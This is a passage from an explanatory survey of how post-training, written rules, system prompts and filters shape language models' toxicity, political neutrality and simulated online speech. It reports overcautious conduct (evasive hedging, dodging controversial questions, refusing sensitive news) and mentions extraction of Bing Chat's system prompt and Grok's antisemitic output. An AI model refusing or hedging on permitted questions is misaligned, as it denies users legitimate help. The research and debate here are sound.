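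To test for offensive speech, the researchers gave the models 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and scored the continuations with Perspective, the automatic toxicity classifier. They chose openings spread evenly from harmless to highly toxic. The models received the openings alone, after an instruction to write a polite, respectful and unbiased continuation, or after an instruction to write a maximally biased and offensive one.

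The table gives the average toxicity score, from 0 to 1, for the versions with 175 billion parameters.

| Model | No instruction | Asked to be respectful | Asked to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| SFT only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| PPO without the pretraining term | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

The often-quoted finding that InstructGPT produces about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 applies only when the prompt includes an instruction to be respectful. With that instruction, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was only 16 percent lower than GPT-3's. Without it, the two models scored almost the same. When the prompt included an instruction to use offensive language, InstructGPT's average score was 40 percent higher than GPT-3's, and nearly twice as high in the 6-billion-parameter versions.

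These results suggest that post-training taught InstructGPT to follow instructions about tone. GPT-3 barely responded to a request for respect. The gap between its respectful and offensive averages was 0.05, compared with 0.20 for InstructGPT. This made InstructGPT easier to use than its base model for simulating an angry commenter, at least if toxicity was the researcher's only concern.

The lack of improvement without an instruction also makes sense, because about 15 percent of the ranked training prompts asked the model to continue a text, and a half-finished hostile sentence looks like such a request. A model that has learned to do what users ask will continue the sentence in the same hostile tone.

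Labelers rated completions of 1,729 of the openings, and their ratings agreed with the automatic scores. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful completion and about as toxic when it did not. The labelers also found every model, including GPT-3, less toxic on average than they would have expected from the opening. GPT-3 may therefore already have been milder than the people whose sentences it was completing, although the labelers' expectations may not match how those people write.

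A model can score low on toxicity without having become polite. Human raters found the SFT model the least toxic, but they also found its continuations the least plausible and liked them least, perhaps because it often wrote very short or broken text. The table also doesn't show that reinforcement learning reversed an improvement made by supervised fine-tuning, because InstructGPT didn't start from the SFT model in the table. That model had trained on the example answers for 16 passes, while InstructGPT started from a version trained for two passes with some original training text mixed in.

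The automatic test also gives little information about how often a model becomes hostile, because the researchers generated only one continuation for each opening, always choosing the most probable next token. Someone simulating a forum would instead sample many comments, including unlikely ones. Two models that gave the same continuation in the test could produce abuse at quite different rates when sampled this way.

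A test of stereotypes produced a similar result. CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in a detail, such as whether a hard worker is named Carl or Jerome. The researchers used *entropy* to measure how evenly each model divided its probability between the two sentences. Entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when one sentence gets all the probability. Without an instruction, the average was 0.41 for both GPT-3 and InstructGPT. An instruction to be respectful lowered it to 0.36 for GPT-3 and 0.24 for InstructGPT. For a single pair, an entropy of 0.24 corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4.

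Ouyang and colleagues count lower entropy as greater bias. But they add that the instructed models seemed to favor one sentence more strongly whether or not it was stereotypical, so the measure may capture confidence more than prejudice. The version trained without the pretraining term had an entropy of 0.33 even with no instruction. Continued training on the pretraining text seems to have kept InstructGPT's probabilities close to the base model's until an instruction prompted it to act as an assistant.

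### Why it hedged

InstructGPT also gave evasive answers to easy questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately. It then discussed the size of the ball and the material of the pumpkin before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

The researchers suspect that this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting what one does not know. Labelers may then have ranked cautious answers higher in general, and the reward model would have learned to score caution highly even when the answer was clear. The researchers did not test this explanation by retraining a model with different instructions, but they thought that collecting examples of the problem could greatly reduce it.

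If they are right, a model could become noncommittal about politics even without a rule about politics. Questions such as whether a city should cap rents involve real uncertainty, which makes a reward model trained to favor caution even more likely to score "it depends" highly. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure this. Their evaluation instructions do limit hedging about political facts. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should correct the false premise instead of calling the matter unclear.

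### Whose preferences the model learned

The 40 or so contractors came through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons, close to the 73 percent agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. Random choices between two options would agree 50 percent of the time.

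The training data usually could not show where those disputes lay, because only one labeler judged most comparisons, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to cost. With one verdict per comparison, a choice all 40 labelers would agree on looks the same as one that would split them 21 to 19. The reward model can pick up some of the disagreement from verdicts on similar prompts, but on a political subject that rarely appears in the data, one labeler's opinion might be nearly all the evidence there is.

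To check whether the model had merely learned the quirks of its labelers, the researchers hired others who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the four training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of labelers in the fifth group 69.6 percent of the time. Both checks suggest that the preferences were common among people hired in this way, but neither check included people outside that labor market.

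Only 19 labelers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of those who gave a nationality, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent (about three people) American. Nearly three quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and about 90 percent had a university degree. The published results don't cover political views, so they don't show whether the group leaned left or right on any country's issues.

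The preferences of researchers and customers counted too. Researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers chose the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees and spread through their networks. Labelers had to guess what each customer wanted without seeing where the answer would appear.

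### RLHF as a survey

Like an opinion survey, this process involves selecting people, asking them questions and combining their answers. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly survey research and partly content moderation, since it also determines what a model may say. They examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onward and found that RLHF fell short of survey standards in construct validity, population definition, aggregation and interpretation.

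InstructGPT illustrates each of these issues. *Construct validity* is whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure, and here a ranking mixed helpfulness, accuracy, tone and agreement into one order. *Population definition* means saying whom the respondents stand for, which is the reference group g in the earlier formula for distributional pluralism. OpenAI had a list of contractors, but it had not sampled them from a wider population. *Aggregation* combined the contractors' choices into one score, and *interpretation* becomes a problem when people call that score "human preferences".

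The instructions people receive can change their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this with a game in which participants compared short routes across a grid. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" and another was asked which path had better immediate outcomes. With nine people in each group, the second wording moved choices slightly but significantly toward routes that earned more points along the way. A third wording, about better decision-making, had no significant effect. Teaching participants how to calculate a score for each route had a clearer effect on their choices. Judging routes in a game is very different from judging political speech, but OpenAI's labelers also received training, detailed instructions and regular feedback. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect the data and the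 model.

More basically, labelers may not always have preferences to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people answered almost at random when surveys repeated the same political question months later. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Using two existing datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

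Removing inconsistent annotators isn't necessarily the right correction, since it could also remove a group that finds the questions unfamiliar or badly worded. Consistent annotators may still interpret a question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons probably reveal real preferences, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. The doubts are strongest for contested judgments such as political neutrality and harmfulness. Finding out how many of InstructGPT's labels were non-attitudes would require the same labelers to judge the same items more than once, and the paper reports no such test.

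Outsiders also have trouble checking the content moderation. Ouyang and colleagues published their instructions for the final evaluations, but their paper omits the ones labelers followed when producing the training data. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that companies may publish rules for a model's behavior without revealing how they turned those rules into instructions for labelers. It also says that, as of 2026, no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

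Ouyang and colleagues had anticipated much of this criticism. They wrote that their labelers were "clearly not representative" of the people whom the models would affect. They aimed to show that the method could fit a model to one particular group for one particular use, and did not claim that researchers, labelers or customers were the right source of preferences. They doubted that any single system could satisfy everyone and suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values. They also questioned simply averaging labelers' preferences. If a text mainly affects a minority, for example, the opinions of labelers from that minority might deserve more weight.

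The two sides therefore agree that the sample was unrepresentative, and disagree about how much admitting this resolves. A company can reasonably build an assistant around the tastes of 40 trained contractors, representative or not, if its customers like the result. But D'Alonzo and colleagues' concern about moderation remains, because the model's rules affect every user, whatever its developers say about representativeness.

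A representative sample of labelers would not make the tuned model representative of public opinion either. Suppose OpenAI had recruited 1,000 randomly chosen adults, and 600 supported a cap on rents while 400 opposed it. Nearly all of them might still prefer an assistant that sets out both sides politely. The reward model would correctly give that answer the highest score, and reinforcement learning would make it the usual reply, even though few of the 1,000 would write anything like it in an argument about their own rent. OpenAI would have learned how the labelers want an assistant to talk to them, but it would have had to ask different questions to learn what they think about rent or how they would say it to a neighbor.

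## How later assistants were taught to handle politics and offence

InstructGPT would explain how to shoplift because OpenAI had trained it to put helpfulness first and had left refusals for later work. Developers of later assistants trained them to avoid harmful answers, then added written rules, some of them about politics. OpenAI's rules are much stricter about hatred than about partisanship. The model can write a one-sided political argument if a user asks for one, but it should refuse to write slurs, no matter who asks.

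### Rewarding harmlessness

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected human preferences about harm separately from preferences about helpfulness. They asked labelers to provoke a model into offensive or dangerous replies and to pick the more harmful of two replies. Training then favored the less harmful one. The reward model works much as it did for InstructGPT, but it gives high scores to different answers. For example, a polite refusal would now normally rank above an insulting limerick a user had requested.

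This training makes insults, threats and instructions for crimes less likely. It can also make models less likely to answer sensitive questions at all, because refusing is an easy way to avoid harm. Anthropic's researchers later wrote that their labelers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the resulting models often dodged controversial questions.

Suppose a useful answer to an innocent question earns 1 point, an answer to a hostile request loses 4, and a refusal scores 0. If p is the probability that a request is hostile, the expected score for answering is

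(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

This is positive only when p is below 0.2. If a quarter of the questions about immigrants and crime come from people looking for insults, and the model can't tell those questions from the others, it scores best by refusing them all, even though three quarters were asked in good faith. A developer can fix this by lowering the penalty or by teaching the model to recognize hostile requests more accurately.

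Developers also teach models to refuse by training them to imitate example conversations in which the assistant declines. This makes a few stock sentences more likely and other responses less likely.

### From labelers' judgments to written rules

Written rules can specify why an answer is bad, which rankings leave out. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, also from 2022, had 23 rules, including rules against threats and insults. Labelers tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and judged whether it had. DeepMind used their judgments to train a separate model to estimate whether an answer broke that rule. A likely violation lowered the answer's reward, so the penalty was tied to a specific rule.

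Anthropic's *constitutional* training uses a model to make most of the judgments about harm. The model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a written principle and revises it. A model also compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace labelers' choices in reinforcement learning. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes one such principle: "Do NOT choose responses that are toxic, racist, or sexist". This training makes outputs less likely if the model classifies them as toxic, racist or sexist, so the result depends on the model's classifications as well as the labelers'.

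OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that methods based on written guidelines are easier to revise than methods based on human preferences. The developer can edit the text and train again without collecting new rankings.

Companies also impose rules without training the model. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the company places before the conversation. Conitzer and Leben recount that in early 2023 users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt, which included an instruction to avoid being "vague, controversial, or off-topic". Companies may also run separate classifiers that block a request or an answer. Journalists from the Financial Times saw the Chinese model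 Yi-large finish an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

A researcher who tests a chatbot through its public app measures the combined effect of its training, system prompt and filters. If the app refuses to play a racist commenter, the underlying model might still be able to.

### Declining, describing and withholding

People use "neutral" for at least three kinds of behavior. A model can decline to discuss a topic, describe several views of it, or withhold its own opinion. The table gives possible replies of each kind to a question about rent caps.

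| Reply | Declines the topic? | Describes several views? | Gives its own opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss that." | Yes | No | No |
| "Supporters want stable rents. Opponents fear a housing shortage." | No | Yes | No |
| "I'd cap them, though opponents have a point about shortages." | No | Yes | Yes |
| A speech for a tenants' union, written at the user's request | No | No | No |

Writing a one-sided speech doesn't commit a model to the opinions in it, any more than it would commit a hired speechwriter. A rule against stating opinions therefore needn't prevent a model from playing a partisan in a simulated debate. A rule against discussing the debate's topic would prevent this, as would a habit of adding the other side's arguments to every speech.

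OpenAI's early guidelines already distinguished between taking a political position and presenting one. In February 2023, after users had complained of political bias in ChatGPT, the company published part of the guidance its reviewers used to rate answers. OpenAI said that it sometimes gave reviewers broad instructions such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics", that they should not favor any political group, and that any bias that still emerged was a bug. Kopytoff (2023) reported in Fortune that on racism, ChatGPT was supposed to offer other people's viewpoints rather than "judge one group as good or bad". But if a user asked it to argue for using more fossil fuels, it was supposed to do so "without qualifiers".

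A blogger at timboucher.ca (2023) tried the fossil-fuel request. ChatGPT first said that it could not take a position on a controversial issue, then gave some arguments and ended with a passage beginning "However". One attempt proves little, but this result would be expected if the reward model had learned a general preference for neutrality from reviewers' ratings, and that preference extended to requests for advocacy.

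### OpenAI's rules since 2025

OpenAI now sets out its rules in the *Model Spec*, a public document first released in May 2024. In a later revision, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to use AI to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. The October 2025 version gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it.

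| Default behavior | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Don't write hateful content about protected groups | Nobody |
| Don't praise or aid violent extremism | Nobody |
| Don't abuse or harass individuals gratuitously | A user or developer who explicitly asks |
| Answer from an objective point of view | A user or developer who explicitly asks |
| Don't swear | A user or developer, even by implication |

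OpenAI's example for the last rule is a user who wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Its example for abuse is a short, balding computer science professor who asks the model to roast him. The model should comply by joking about his height and hairline.

Suppose a researcher wants this model to play the commenters in an argument about rent. If the prompt asks for abuse, a simulated tenant may call the landlord a greedy liar, because landlords are not a protected group, but may not insult the landlord's religion. The researcher can have the model translate or classify real comments containing such insults, but OpenAI makes no exception for research that would let the model write new ones. The model may also quote a hateful slogan to explain why it is harmful, though this is more useful for teaching history than for simulating a forum.

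OpenAI's rules are looser for political speech. On contested moral questions such as euthanasia, the model should by default describe laws, norms and different perspectives without taking a stance. It should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each space according to its evidence and how widely people accept it. This resembles Overton pluralism, the aim of covering the reasonable answers to a question within one reply. When a user asks for one side, the model should generally provide it. OpenAI's examples include arguments for limiting buildings to three stories and for Stalin as a good leader, although the sample answer on Stalin also mentions the millions of deaths his regime was responsible for.

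OpenAI also says that refusing to engage with controversial topics can steer users, as can hiding relevant facts. In its examples, the model withholds an opinion but continues the conversation. On affirmative action, it may answer that it has no opinion and offer to present several perspectives. When a user insists that it pick a side in a debate, it announces that it is flipping an imaginary coin.

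The default doesn't cover every question, since the model should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Deciding which questions are contested is therefore itself a value judgment. OpenAI concedes that its approach may be controversial because the model may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency and acting with care. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side on political questions when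 asked but should otherwise approach them objectively. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same chain of command.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds defaults on following relevant social norms, which could affect simulated speech. In an abusive forum, the relevant norms could be the forum's own or those of polite society, and the two would produce very different commenters.

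OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document, so the rules are good evidence of what the company is training for but weaker evidence of what a given model will write.

### How companies test their own models

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, OpenAI turned its rules into a test. As The Decoder describes it, the company used about 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics, with wording that ranged from liberal through neutral to conservative. A grader looked for five faults:

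- dismissing the user's viewpoint,
- escalating the user's political rhetoric,
- presenting political opinions as the model's own,
- covering one side more fully than the other,
- refusing to engage with a political question without good reason.

A model that declines every political question would score badly on refusals, even if it never expresses a political opinion. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was about 30 percent less biased than its earlier models and generally stayed neutral on balanced or mildly slanted prompts. Moderate bias appeared mostly on emotionally charged prompts. Strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the difference seemed smaller than in earlier models.

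The 30 percent is a reduction in OpenAI's own score, and the company wrote both the rules and the test. Windows Central notes that OpenAI also calls political bias an open research problem because the industry has no agreed definition. An ordinary forum user might answer a political question with an opinion and some angry rhetoric, but OpenAI's grader would count both against a model. A model's default answers are therefore rated as less biased when they are less like the way people argue online.

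Anthropic trains its Claude models partly toward written character traits. One describes Claude as trying to present objective data without suggesting that people should change their minds. In November 2025, Anthropic described its test for political bias, whose results it has reported for each model since Claude Sonnet 3.7. The company gives a model pairs of prompts on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and compares the answers. One prompt might ask for an essay in favor of rent caps and the other for an essay against them. A model that wrote a persuasive essay for the first and three hedged paragraphs for the second would do poorly.

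Paired prompts are well suited to finding unequal treatment because each answer can be compared with the other. They don't show whether either essay resembles what supporters or opponents would write, so two equally bland essays could pass.

Another approach is to ask the people whose views the model describes. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes *maximum equal approval*. As many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the approval rate should be the same on both sides. Suppose 80 percent of rent-cap supporters and 50 percent of opponents consider one answer fair, while 60 percent of each side approve of another. Stray's rule favors the second answer, even though the first has more approval overall if the two sides are equally large (65 percent against 60).

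Stray rejects several simpler definitions. An AI trained to have no effect on people's beliefs might lie to stop someone from changing their mind. Requiring true statements isn't enough, because a selection of true facts can mislead. He also considers "objectivity", the word OpenAI uses for its default, too incoherent to be a useful standard. His own definition still requires someone to decide who the sides are. It also doesn't account for how many people belong to each, so a model could satisfy it and give a pollster no information about public opinion.

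### What governments and owners require

President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them. Although this principle is general, the order cites diversity, equity and inclusion, which is associated with the American left, as an example of ideological dogma. The order covers only government purchases, so a company may sell a different model to everyone else, but maintaining two versions costs money.

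China's rules of August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the internet regulator makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but on permitted topics they take the government's side, for example by repeating party positions on Taiwan.

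The Chinese rules also affect models made elsewhere. Western models tend to give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese. Ball and Hackemann attribute this to the government's influence over the Chinese text available for training, which could have this effect without any Western developer intending it.

A company's owner can impose a political line on a model without a government requiring it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it wants its model Grok to seek the truth. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently through changes to its system prompt. After xAI instructed Grok in one update to be more "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler and produced antisemitic replies.

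The episode shows that a tuned model can retain much of its capacity for hostile speech, since a short instruction was apparently enough to bring it out in Grok. A company can also change a chatbot's politics overnight, so researchers who use one should record the date and, if possible, the system prompt.

### The case for the rules, and against them

Harassment is the clearest case for restrictions. A person who wants to torment a classmate may run out of ideas, as the user does in one of OpenAI's examples, but a model can write a thousand different insults with little effort from the user. The bully can still insult people without a model, so a refusal prevents only the abuse the model would have added. That could be a large amount, because there are many users and each message takes so little effort.

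Persuasion is a different problem because it doesn't require a malicious user. Stray expects AI systems to become the main way people learn about the world, including politics, and cites research finding that they already influence political views. A slanted newspaper competes with other newspapers, but if hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, a small slant in one could reach more readers than any newspaper does. Most of those readers would not have chosen the model for its politics.

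OpenAI argues that people can use ChatGPT to explore ideas only if they trust it to be objective. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Many models could be prompted to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. This finding supports neutrality as a product feature, but it doesn't show that the trusted answers were more accurate or better reflected the range of views.

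Ball and Hackemann discuss, without endorsing, the libertarian objection that adults should be free to decide what to read and write. People can draft a radical pamphlet in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to check it. The comparison is weaker for persuasion and mass harassment, because Word doesn't write the pamphlet. It works better when a model refuses to give someone information they asked for.

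The rules also cause problems, mainly for researchers. People who study hate speech may need realistic examples of it, but the model is supposed to avoid producing them. A company can't easily tell these researchers from users who want to send abuse, and OpenAI's rule on hateful content doesn't distinguish between them. This is defensible as a general safety policy, since anyone can claim to be doing research.

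### The censorship argument

Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment research supplies tools for censorship. *Alignment* here means making a model behave according to someone's intentions and values, and the techniques work whatever those values are. For example, the method that trains a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also train it to refuse questions about a massacre.

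They compare three points of control. Filtering the pretraining data has the deepest effect, because a model can't easily produce facts it never learned, but it requires enormous resources and access to the whole training process. Post-training requires fewer resources and has persistent effects, although users can sometimes get around them. System prompts and output filters take little time and few resources to change, but they leave the model's knowledge intact.

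They call alignment misuse when it violates internationally recognized human rights, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. They don't count every restriction as misuse, since societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins. They consider the risk of misuse urgent because more people now get information from AI, a handful of companies make the leading models, and authoritarian government is spreading. In a survey of six countries, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025.

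The best reply is that censors don't depend on this research. A government can block a foreign model entirely, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Filtering finished answers, as seems to have happened with Yi-large, doesn't require a carefully aligned model either. Developers also need precise control to stop a model from refusing harmless political questions, as OpenAI's rules and test both call for.

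This reply is stronger for censorship than for manipulation. Users notice when a government blocks a model or when an answer disappears. They are much less likely to notice when a fluent answer leaves out one side's best argument. Producing such answers reliably takes the kind of control that alignment researchers are trying to improve. Laws may not solve this problem. Ball and Hackemann point out that European rules forbid some forms of manipulation but are difficult to enforce on foreign models. In the United States, the Constitution would probably stop the government from censoring a model, but it might also protect a private company that slants its own.

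They don't want alignment research to stop, because poorly aligned models can do serious harm too. They ask for disclosure of training methods, for competing models, and for tests that can detect suppressed information without the developer's help. Such tests seem especially important because they would work even when the developer or the government is hiding the information. Existing tests mostly cover narrow cases, such as Chinese censorship or a left-to-right scale for a single country.

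### When the research itself breaks the rules

Even if a model will write political text, the company's terms may forbid it. Savoy (2024), in *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?*, had two GPT models write State of the Union addresses for six presidents, from Ronald Reagan to Joe Biden. He generated ten versions of each speech with each model, 740 in all, and compared them with the real ones. In a typical prompt, he began by stating that he was Ronald Reagan and needed a speech for January 1982.

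OpenAI warned Savoy's organization to stop violating its usage policies, which restricted political campaigning and lobbying. It might have suspended the organization's access if the organization had not complied within three days. Savoy was comparing the style of old speeches, and Reagan was no longer running for office, but a request to write a president's speech looks much the same whether it comes from a campaign or a researcher.

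The models' speeches were more cheerful than the presidents'. Words for positive emotions made up 7.2 to 7.3 percent of the models' text and 4.3 percent of the presidents'. Words for negative emotions made up 1.0 to 1.3 percent of the models' text and 2.1 percent of the presidents'. Savoy had no base model for comparison, so the difference could come from the prompts or the models' general style as well as from post-training. He also included the real address for that year in each prompt, so the models had a less cheerful example to work from.

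## What happens to hostile and offensive speech

Savoy's generated speeches were more cheerful than the originals, but State of the Union addresses rarely contain insults, so replies to online news are a harder test. In *Evaluating the Realism of LLM-powered Social Agents*, Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues (2026) took 58,555 replies that people posted to 5,631 Spanish news items and had five tuned models each write the same number. The real replies come from Hatemedia, a collection of website comments and X posts from January 2021 in which annotators labeled hate speech by hand.

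### Replies to Spanish news

For every real reply to a news item, each model wrote its own reply to the same item while playing a fictional user. The prompt described the user's age, gender, occupation, education, personality and interests, and asked for a natural social media style with some human bias. It did not include the user's political affiliation or any earlier posts. Some models had refused to react to sensitive stories in early trials, so the researchers used variants that refused less often where necessary.

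The models still wrote almost no hate speech. An automatic detector found six hateful replies from Mistral 24B, one each from Llama 8B and Qwen3, and none from Mistral 7B or GPT-OSS. In the wider Hatemedia collection, 4.03 percent of replies were hateful. At that rate, a set of this size would contain about 2,360 hateful replies.

The comparison is slightly uneven, because people labeled the real replies and software labeled the generated ones. In a test on real replies, the software caught only 46 percent of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged about 0.9 percent of the rest. At those error rates, it would flag about 2.7 percent of replies if 4.03 percent were hateful, which is still hundreds of times the highest rate for any model. It would wrongly flag about 500 of 58,555 harmless human replies, so the generated replies apparently lacked even the rough language that it wrongly flags as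 hateful.

Llama 8B and Mistral 24B wrote negative replies 67 and 71 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for people, while 93 percent of GPT-OSS's replies were positive. A tuned model can therefore write negative comments about the news as often as the public does and still leave out the abuse, so a realistic share of negative comments is poor evidence of realistic hostility.

Buitrago López and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, safety training and the prompt all contributed. The prompt may have mattered quite a lot, because it listed enthusiasm, curiosity, doubt and surprise as examples of emotions to express, but not anger or contempt. The study included no base models, so it cannot separate these causes.

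### Fine-tuning on real replies

The researchers then fine-tuned all five models on 16,567 pairs of posts and replies from Hatemedia and the social network Bluesky, excluding the news items used in the test. In the table, sentiment mismatch is the total variation distance between the model's and the public's shares of negative, neutral and positive replies. MAUVE measures how much two collections of text overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell shows the values before and after fine-tuning.

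| Model | Replies flagged as hateful | Sentiment mismatch | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.002% → 0.01% | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.010 → 0.011 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% → 5.5% | 0.31 → 0.05 | 0.009 → 0.182 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.01% → 0.04% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.008 → 0.010 |
| Qwen3 | 0.002% → 2.6% | 0.55 → 0.08 | 0.007 → 0.143 |
| GPT-OSS | 0% → 0.02% | 0.84 → 0.17 | 0.014 → 0.013 |

Mistral 7B came closest to the public's sentiment but produced twice as much hate speech as the public, while Qwen3 produced about the right amount. Both rates are compared with the 2.7 percent of real replies that the detector would probably flag. This is a fairer baseline than the real rate of 4.03 percent, which Qwen3 seems to fall short of.

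The overshoot may partly come from the training data. The researchers deliberately selected hateful examples from Hatemedia because tuned models rarely produce such language, so a model that accurately learned the data's proportions could produce more hateful speech than the public does. This doesn't explain why the same data left three models near zero, and neither does model size, since the larger Mistral model changed much less than the smaller one. GPT-OSS's output lost most of its optimism but became repetitive, with the share of distinct four-word sequences falling from 81 to 19 percent.

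Even the best overlap scores, 0.18 and 0.14, are far below 1. The hate figures are also totals across all the news, so a model could produce the right amount of hate speech under the wrong stories.

### Base and tuned models on social media

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, included base models, which the Spanish study lacked. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies in the style of particular users of X, Bluesky and a Reddit forum about politics, then trained a classifier to tell the generated replies from real ones. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so lower accuracy means more humanlike text.

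When the prompt contained a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time for every model. It was least accurate on the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus, a Swiss open model. Better prompts lowered its accuracy on these models to between 75 and 85 percent in most cases. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies reduced it, as did adding related posts by the same user, but a description of the user's personality made little difference. Fine-tuning had mixed effects and sometimes made base models easier to detect. A Llama base model with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than smaller ones.

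Toxicity scores were among the features that most helped the classifier on all three platforms. On X and Reddit they became more important after better prompts had reduced other differences, such as the number of hashtags. This is consistent with the absence of hate speech in the Spanish replies, but it doesn't prove that the models were too polite, because toxicity scores could help the classifier whether the models' text or the human text was more toxic.

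Base models are also not better at everything a simulation needs. Llama 8B and Apertus were hard to detect, yet they were among the models whose emotional and topical vocabulary differed from people's in the most ways. The prompts that made replies harder to detect also moved them further in meaning from what the user had written, so a researcher may get a comment that is convincingly angry, but about the wrong thing. On Reddit, the median similarity to the user's own reply fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

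### Calm replies and "uncensored" models

How emotional a tuned model sounds depends partly on whether it speaks as an assistant or as someone else. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, gave four tuned models about 23,000 Twitter and Reddit posts on climate change. In one task, the model received only a post and replied to it. In the other, it had to imagine being the post's author and continue the text. An automatic classifier identified the main emotion in each output.

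When Google's Gemma replied to emotional Reddit comments, more than half of its replies were neutral, whether the comment was angry, sad, fearful or joyful. When it continued the comments as their author, 34 percent of its continuations of angry comments were also angry. Across the models, anger and fear were generally stronger in continuations than in replies, though most of the generated text was less intense than the human originals. The neutral replies show how a model responds as an assistant, but they are weaker evidence about how it simulates forum users, because it wasn't asked to sound like one.

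Calm replies can accumulate in a simulation. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) had 100 simulated users post, reply and follow each other for 21 virtual days. They based the users' political coalitions, activity and average toxicity on Twitter data from the 2022 Italian election. To avoid refusals, they used "uncensored" versions of two Llama models. The simulated posts still varied less in tone and toxicity than the real ones and leaned toward neutrality.

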